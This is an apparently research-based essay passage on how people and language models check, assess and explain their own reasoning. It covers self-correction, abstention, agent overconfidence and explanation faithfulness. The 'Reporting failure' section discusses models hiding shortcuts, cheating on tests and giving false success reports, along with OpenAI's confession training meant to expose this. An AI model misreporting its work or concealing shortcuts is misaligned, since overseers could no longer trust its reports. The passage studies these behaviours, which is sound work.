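People might simply do better the second time they see a problem. The second experiment checked this by having 174 new participants give a quick, intuitive answer to each problem first. They then wrote an argument for it, with the option of changing the answer, and only after that came the swap. These are the results on the swapped problem for the participants who didn't notice:

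| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the quick answer while writing an argument | 24% | 20% |
| Rejected their own argument when it seemed to be someone else's | 43% | 69% |

Reading their own argument as someone else's made people more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, but writing the argument did not.

Besides changing the apparent author, the swap made people think they had given a different answer, so they were reading an argument against their own position. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement makes people careful, since people also examine other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test that fits this view, in which people evaluated equally strong arguments in much the same way whether they came from a highly trusted or a highly distrusted source. An author who pretends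 that a stranger wrote her draft may therefore gain little if she still agrees with everything in it.

The improvement in people's answers is also smaller than it looks. On the swapped problem, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. But people first chose among five answers and then between two, one of which was always right. Choosing between those two at random would have given 50% correct.

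The exclusions also matter because, in the second experiment, 61% of those who had answered the swapped problem correctly noticed the trick, compared with 30% of those who had answered it wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article named after the study, suggests that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention. Some may also have noticed more than they reported. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a switch without saying so.

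Trouche and colleagues suggest that judging one's own arguments leniently may be efficient in conversation. A speaker can open with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, so she doesn't have to work out every objection in advance. This doesn't work when she is alone, because nobody is there to object.

### Asking a model to review its answer

A language model can criticize its own answers if prompted to. Early studies reported that this improved the answers, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

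Huang and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which the model had no outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| | First answer | After review, using the answer key to stop | After review, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
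| GPT-4, mathematics word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The gains with the answer key are weak evidence of self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every case. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking a model to review an answer may also suggest that something is wrong with it, and the wording of the request made a big difference. Llama 2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from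 62% to between 43.5% and 58% after one review, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%, but on only 200 questions, so some of those drops could be due to chance.

Reviewing answers can also be less accurate than asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers to the mathematics problems, 83.0% of their final answers were correct after nine responses, compared with 88.2% when the most common of nine separate answers was used.

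Later work separates finding an error from fixing it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Gladys Tyen and others found that models could fix an error when told where it was, but couldn't find it themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A simple explanation is that a stronger model already gets the easier problems right, so its remaining errors are on harder ones.

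### The same error in two places

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

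blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. It is zero if the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 if the model corrects the user's errors but never its own.

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, averaged 41.4% over three sets of questions:

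| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Mathematics word problems | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Harder mathematics | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

Claude could clearly answer the trivial questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to correct those errors. But part of the effect may come from the conversation format. "The answer is 3" is a complete reply, so the model can stop there, whereas when the error is in the user's message, the model still has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who seems to have made the error from that of where it appears in the conversation.

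Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the open models by 89.3% on average. When the error was in their own reply, their accuracy rose from 50% to 96% on trivial questions, from 18% to 80% on word problems and from 20% to 50% on harder mathematics. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every inserted answer was wrong, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

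Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. The examples used to train ordinary assistants are mostly polished answers, and in most of the collections he examined, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76%, even though less than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, while most of the test questions were.

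He also compared the activations of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised Llama's accuracy on word problems from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was still well below the 65% that Llama reached when the error was in the user's message. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

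Reasoning models were only slightly worse at correcting errors in their own replies than errors elsewhere, and some were slightly better. This is the main change since Huang and colleagues' study. Developers now train many models by rewarding correct final answers, so a model is more likely to be rewarded if it goes back and fixes a mistake.

### Corrections that never appear in the text

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. They put a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's earlier thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In other trials they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the model's memory. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these kinds of repetition made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly.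 Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the claim in 53% of trials without the repetition and in 93% of trials where it was repeated as a user message.

Each figure comes from only 30 trials, and the comparison mixes two changes, repeating the claim and giving it a new label, because the version without a new label didn't repeat the claim. To separate them, the researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, with the claim repeated inside plain brackets or tags that didn't attribute it to anyone. Repeating the claim this way accounted for part of the increase, and the label added a further increase.

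Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so a new label mainly made them point it out. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same behaviour in models from DeepSeek's R1 family. On word problems with an inserted error, they gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their written reasoning, and openly corrected it in under 6%. Qwen3-4B, another small reasoning model, openly recovered from 43% of the errors in word problems and 82% of those in harder mathematics. Counting only written corrections can therefore underestimate how often a model recovers, while checking only final answers can't show whether it would have pointed out the error.

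### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

A model that can add 1 and 1 has the knowledge to correct an answer of "3" when it checks. Its own mistakes are more likely to come from missing knowledge or a repeated misreading, which checking again won't fix. Tsui therefore inserted errors to test whether models use the knowledge they have, and he warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

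Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's mistakes, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems from one set raised the figures only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Tsui treats the first range as a minimum for the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, though some of the corrections might be lucky second attempts. Presenting an error as someone else's helped far less with real mistakes than with inserted ones, at least in models of this size.

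The people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments rejected about two thirds of their own arguments for wrong answers, but they were shown the correct answer, labelled as their own. Tsui's models were not shown the correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better than models at checking their own reasoning.

A model may also explain a mistake well and still be just as likely to repeat it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, compared each model's explanation of its own error with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the quality of the explanation did not always match the model's accuracy or confidence.

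### The ceiling on self-checking

Suppose a reasoner gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, then checks them all and fixes every error it finds. The check misses one error in ten. If the check is independent, meaning that it is equally likely to miss any of the errors, it misses 10, leaving 1% of the answers wrong.

Now suppose the check shares the flaw behind 80 of the 100 errors. Perhaps the reasoner believes a false formula and uses the same formula to check. The check misses all 80, and it also misses one in ten of the other 20, so 82 errors remain, or 8.2%. In general,

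remaining error rate = e × [s + (1 − s)m]

where e is the original error rate, s the share of errors for which the check has the same flaw, and m the share of the other errors that it misses. A second check of the same kind would bring the rate down to about 8.02%, and no number of further checks would bring it below 8%.

The calculation assumes that checking never does harm. If the reasoner also changes 5% of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, that adds 45 errors. With the shared flaw, the total is then 127, up from 100 before the check. This check fixes only 18 errors, so it helps only if it makes fewer than 18 right answers (2%) wrong. GPT-3.5's review of the common-sense questions was an extreme case of a check doing more harm than good.

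*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work arrives as outside input. The model may then catch errors it missed because they were in its own reply. But the reviewer is the same model, so it will still treat a false formula it has learned as correct. Running a program, measuring something or asking a person with different training can catch such errors, because these checks tend to fail for different reasons than the model does.

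### A gauge that confirms itself

In 1986 William Alston described a more general form of this limit. He called an argument epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that we could get only from that source. His main example was sense perception. We can list many occasions when our eyes were right, but we know they were right only by looking again or by using other senses, whose reliability we would have to check in the same way.

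Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example of bootstrapping in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that she has never tested. The gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From the reading and this belief, she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The term comes from the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

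A little probability theory shows what is wrong with it. Evidence changes the odds that a gauge is reliable according to how much more likely that evidence is if the gauge is reliable:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if reliable) ÷ P(evidence if unreliable)

Roxanne's evidence is that the gauge "agreed" with the tank every time. Since she learned about the tank only from the gauge, they would agree every time even if the needle were stuck. The probability of agreement is 1 whether the gauge works or is stuck, so the agreement doesn't change the odds that it works.

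Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, then on this theory she knows each time that the tank is full, and it is hard to say why she can't then come to know that the gauge is reliable. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. But if we had to know that a source is reliable first, we could never come to know anything, because we would need another source to tell us, and we would have to know that that one is reliable too.

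Alston thought that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion if the source it relies on is in fact reliable. But he conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could defend her method in the same way, so such arguments can't help anyone decide which sources to trust. Michael Titelbaum rejects procedures like Roxanne's because they could never have produced evidence against the gauge. On his view, Roxanne can know how much fuel she has, but she hasn't tested the gauge. This fits the probability calculation well, but it doesn't explain how we know that our most basic sources, such as perception and memory, are reliable.

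Most self-checks are better than Roxanne's because they can fail, as when a second look at an answer disagrees with the first. Passing a check is stronger evidence that an answer is right when fewer wrong answers pass too. In the example with 1,000 answers, assuming that neither check rejects a right answer, 98.9% of the answers that pass the independent check are right. For the check with the shared flaw, the figure is 91.6%, barely more than the 90% before any checking. Like Roxanne's check, it can't catch the 80 errors that come from the shared flaw, because those answers are certain to pass.

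### When the self-assessment knows less than the reasoner

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that giving up a conclusion because of a negative self-assessment can make a model worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound. He imagines an AI agent that correctly finds a security flaw in some software. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't identify a mistake. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but continues to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that the belief isn't justified.

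Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when its reasoning is sound but it is warned that it may have made a mistake. On one view, the warning takes away its justification, so it should drop its conclusion. Titelbaum holds that it should instead drop the judgment that the conclusion isn't justified, since its reasoning was sound. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think that both the conclusion and the judgment can be reasonable. But she also argues, on practical grounds, that someone who can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones does better to heed them all, if most are accurate.

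Agolli replies that an artificial agent might be able to tell sound conclusions from unsound ones even though it can't do so through self-assessment. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 warnings that a conclusion is unsound, each about a different conclusion, and 900 are accurate. It gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping an unsound conclusion and gets nothing for giving one up. Giving up everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose also that an internal signal, unavailable to its self-assessment, is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Keeping only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50.

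The self-assessment, meanwhile, has a clue of its own, such as the result of a partial check:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Signal present, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Signal absent, self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Signal absent, self-assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But following it would change the agent's conclusion only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment marks as wrong, and the self-assessment is mistaken in 57 of those. Always following it would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. A checker can therefore be reliable overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would change the outcome.

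Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the self-assessment. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, only 1 of the 39 that the self-assessment approves is unsound, compared with 44 of the 101 that it rejects. He therefore proposes that a rejection should lead to further checking instead of automatic withdrawal. Ideally, the self-assessment would also take into account how often the conclusions the agent keeps turn out to be sound. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, as long as someone established that track record by comparing the conclusions with the facts.

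Agolli cites some evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. In a 2025 study by Hadas Orgad and others, a probe separated one model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of questions, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model. But he stresses that such studies measure whether answers are correct, while his argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. He also stresses that they don't show that any current system works like the agent in his example.

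The example also depends on a very accurate signal. Because unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones nine to one, the signal has to be more than nine times as likely to appear with a sound conclusion as with an unsound one. In the example, it is 19 times as likely. A yes-or-no signal with the probe's AUROC of 0.85 could appear with 85% of the sound conclusions and 15% of the unsound ones. The agent would then keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 unsound ones and score −50, so it would do better to heed every warning. A graded signal could still help if the agent kept only the conclusions for which it was strongest.

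## Using self-assessment to decide when to answer, stop or report failure

Psychologists call judging one's own thinking "monitoring" and acting on that judgment "control". A contestant who judges that they are only 60% sure of an answer is monitoring, and deciding whether to give that answer is control. The survey by Liu and colleagues applies the same distinction to language models. Good monitoring doesn't guarantee good control, because someone can doubt an answer and still give it.

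Suppose a user tells a model to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three things the model must do to comply: treat declining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the 75%. A model with an excellent estimate can still fail at the other two.

### Declining to answer

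Agolli cites two 2026 studies that seem to disagree about whether confidence guides abstention, which means declining to answer because the chance of being right is too low.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option trivia questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round, measured from token probabilities, predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty or content did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

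GPT-4o didn't use this signal very efficiently, though. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% right when it could choose which to answer. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If we assume bell-shaped distributions of confidence, as in signal detection theory, a model with that AUROC could have got about 94% right by answering only the 43.4% of questions it was most confident about.

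To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Changing the activations this way therefore affects abstention. However, the researchers sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to declining, so the difference in activations may partly represent the choice to decline rather than confidence alone.

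The second study tested whether models decline more when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering pays only above 91% confidence, and with a penalty of 100, only above 99%. The models hardly declined more often as the penalty rose. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more and rescaled for the size of the penalty:

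| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score if a program decides from its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All four models scored below 0, the score for never answering. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. A simple program that made the decision by comparing their stated confidence with the break-even point did much better, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using. But the program's scores were still negative, because the stated confidence was far too high. Expected calibration error on this exam was at least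 0.47 for every model tested, so Wang and colleagues are too generous when they suggest that the models know how uncertain they are and merely fail to act on it.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Kumaran and colleagues compared questions on which a model was more or less confident, while Wang and colleagues changed the penalty for a mistake. A model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still use the same confidence cutoff whether the penalty is one point or a hundred.

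Kumaran and colleagues also told models what confidence cutoff to use, and the models followed it only loosely. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question. Given the same wording, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at every cutoff below 80%. Rewording the instruction often helped. Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a cutoff of 100% with 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried.

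### When more abstention isn't obedience

Abstention rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how the prompt is worded. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions, using a stated answer threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues recommend. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of raising it. The models abstained more because the line offered that option, not because they were applying the threshold.

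Many individual decisions also didn't fit any fixed level of confidence. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure to answer it, it should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure. In the worst case, a model broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

Moon tested whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being correct. He showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If the probability was 70%, for example, the model should give the answer with a threshold of 50% and withhold it with a threshold of 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. So, at least in this format, they would have failed even if they had known their chances exactly.

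Developers can have a program apply the threshold instead. Moon took the probability that a model gave to its answer being true and corrected it using questions with known answers. Applying a 50% threshold to the corrected probability worked better than inviting the model to abstain. But at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than the invitation when he made the correction on one trivia set and applied it to another. One model trained on two thresholds didn't reliably follow others, and it stopped abstaining when he added a single line to the prompt.

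Moon's main results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, but he reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested declined more questions as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a model that always declines. Under this scoring rule, a model scores that low only if the share of its answers that are right is below the threshold.

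### Forecasting success on a task

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task with tools, can work for a long time before it fails, so it would be useful to know in advance which tasks to give it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' predictions partly distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

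Next, they offered the models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the tasks it could do would earn a model an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

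By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since it got no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. If a model accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 60% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 10 cents per contract offered. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half of the time.

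Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on overly optimistic estimates. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, because the penalty for failure never changed in the contract task. But Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions, so a model that declined contracts despite high stated confidence could count as cautious instead of inconsistent.

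Predictions don't necessarily improve once the work has started. In a third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software and estimated their chances of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder programming tasks. A second copy of each model inspected the work and estimated its chance of success.

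| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted from the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Gemini's average predicted chance of success was 99% before work started. The estimates fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An engineer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

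The estimates moved in the opposite direction from those of the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the copy in this study was judging a record of someone else's unfinished work and had instructions to look for signs of confusion.

Seeing the finished work also didn't help the models tell success from failure. The AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, each slightly lower than before the work began. With only 100 tasks, those drops could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

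### People's forecasts of their own work

People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

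The usual explanation is that people imagine the steps of the current project and neglect their record on earlier ones. Barkan and colleagues' models similarly kept predicting success on most contracts after failing half of the earlier ones. But the models predicted whether they would succeed, while the students predicted how long they would take, so the results don't show which group is more optimistic.

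People can misjudge their work even after they have finished it. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

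The developers got little feedback, which makes their mistake easier to understand. Each did a task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but these developers could have used AI for years without finding out whether it saved them time.

The slowdown is a poor guide to how later tools affect developers' speed. In a follow-up experiment that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers chose not to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. The original trial is still good evidence that experienced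 people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

### Reporting failure

Agents usually say the task is done when they hand over their work, but the results of Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this claim deserves little trust without a separate check. When a second copy of a model reviewed work that had failed, it put the chance of success at 70% or higher in 72% of cases. That figure may be too high, partly because the reviewers couldn't run the code, though working agents often can. The researchers also counted any solution that failed the benchmark's tests as a failure, and those tests may sometimes reject correct work.

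Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the 72% to 45%. With GPT, the request lowered confidence about equally for successful and failed work, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect. With Claude, it lowered confidence by 16 points on failed work and 8 points on successful work. This suggests that the search found some real problems, though the difference could be due to chance.

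These reviewers may have believed the work was correct. A model can also give a false report by leaving out information it has about its own shortcut. VentureBeat's *The "truth serum" for AI* traces such dishonesty partly to training that rewards a mix of objectives, including correctness, style and safety. If training rewards a model more for looking successful than for admitting a shortcut, it can teach the model to hide the shortcut.

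OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a possible remedy in which the model, after answering, writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

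Separating the two rewards removes the incentive to lie. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and gets 1 point for its answer, and an honest confession earns another point. If the model lost the first point by admitting that it cheated, it would get 1 point in total for confessing and 2 for a lie that nobody caught. With separate rewards, it gets 2 points for confessing and at most 2 for lying.

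OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this is a share of all cases, it doesn't show how often the model failed to confess after breaking its instructions. That rate would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

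OpenAI calls the confession method an early proof of concept. It reveals misbehaviour without preventing it, and the training depends on a judge that can recognise a dishonest confession. It also can't make a model report a mistake it hasn't noticed. An agent that wrongly believes its code works can give an honest confession and still leave the user with broken software.

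## Whether the reasons given are the reasons that operated

A model can be mistaken about why it gave an answer as well as about whether the answer is correct. Suppose a company asks a language model which of two applicants to hire. The model picks the applicant whose CV comes first in the prompt and says she has more experience, which is true. But if it picked her because her CV came first, the explanation gives no reason to trust its next recommendation, when the weaker applicant's CV may come first.

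A reader can check each line of a mathematical proof without knowing how the author found it. Most explanations aren't that complete, so they can support an answer only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the answer.

### Stockings, cords and detergent

People often give reasons that can't have been the real ones, like the participants who explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that this is normal. They held that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and, when asked for their reasons, work out what would plausibly have caused the judgment.

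Their best-known experiment was presented as a consumer survey in a shop. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

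In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

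About a third of participants accepted that the words had probably had an effect once the researchers suggested it. But their agreement doesn't necessarily show insight. For one target word, the number of people who reported an influence was 244% of the number the cue had probably influenced, and for another, nobody reported an influence.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same problem in an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

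### Could an onlooker have given the same reasons?

If people guess at their reasons, an onlooker should guess about as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file and judge her. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. They compared groups that had read different versions to calculate how much each fact changed the judgments. The women also reported how much each fact had influenced them, and observers who hadn't read any file guessed how much each fact would influence them.

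| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of women's reports with real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right about what had affected their judgment of her intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98), since it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other three judgments, the women's reports were nearly useless but still closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description. Researchers now require the same evidence of privileged access from language models.

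These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares averages for only five facts. With five points, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about four times in ten. The design also can't show whether any individual was right about what influenced her. Each woman read only one version of the file, so if one said the coffee had put her off, we can't tell whether it really put her off more than it did the others.

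Smith and Miller made a broader attack in 1978, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women did have some access to their reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

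Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the choices in the stocking experiment. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. With identical stockings, she will end up with the right-most pair. Her rule and the order in which she looked explain her choice, so she is arguably right to deny that she chose the pair for its position. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a similar habit themselves but still counted the denials as errors. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding, and so isn't about introspection.

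That distinction matters to philosophers of mind, but less to someone deciding whether to rely on a judgment. A buyer who asks why the shopper recommends those stockings needs to know that the shopper would not have chosen an identical pair placed on the left.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They granted that people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the studies can't rule out people sometimes being accurate, for instance if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision. The studies still support the narrower claim that a confident and sensible explanation given afterwards is weak evidence about what caused the choice.

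### Explanations that people only think they have

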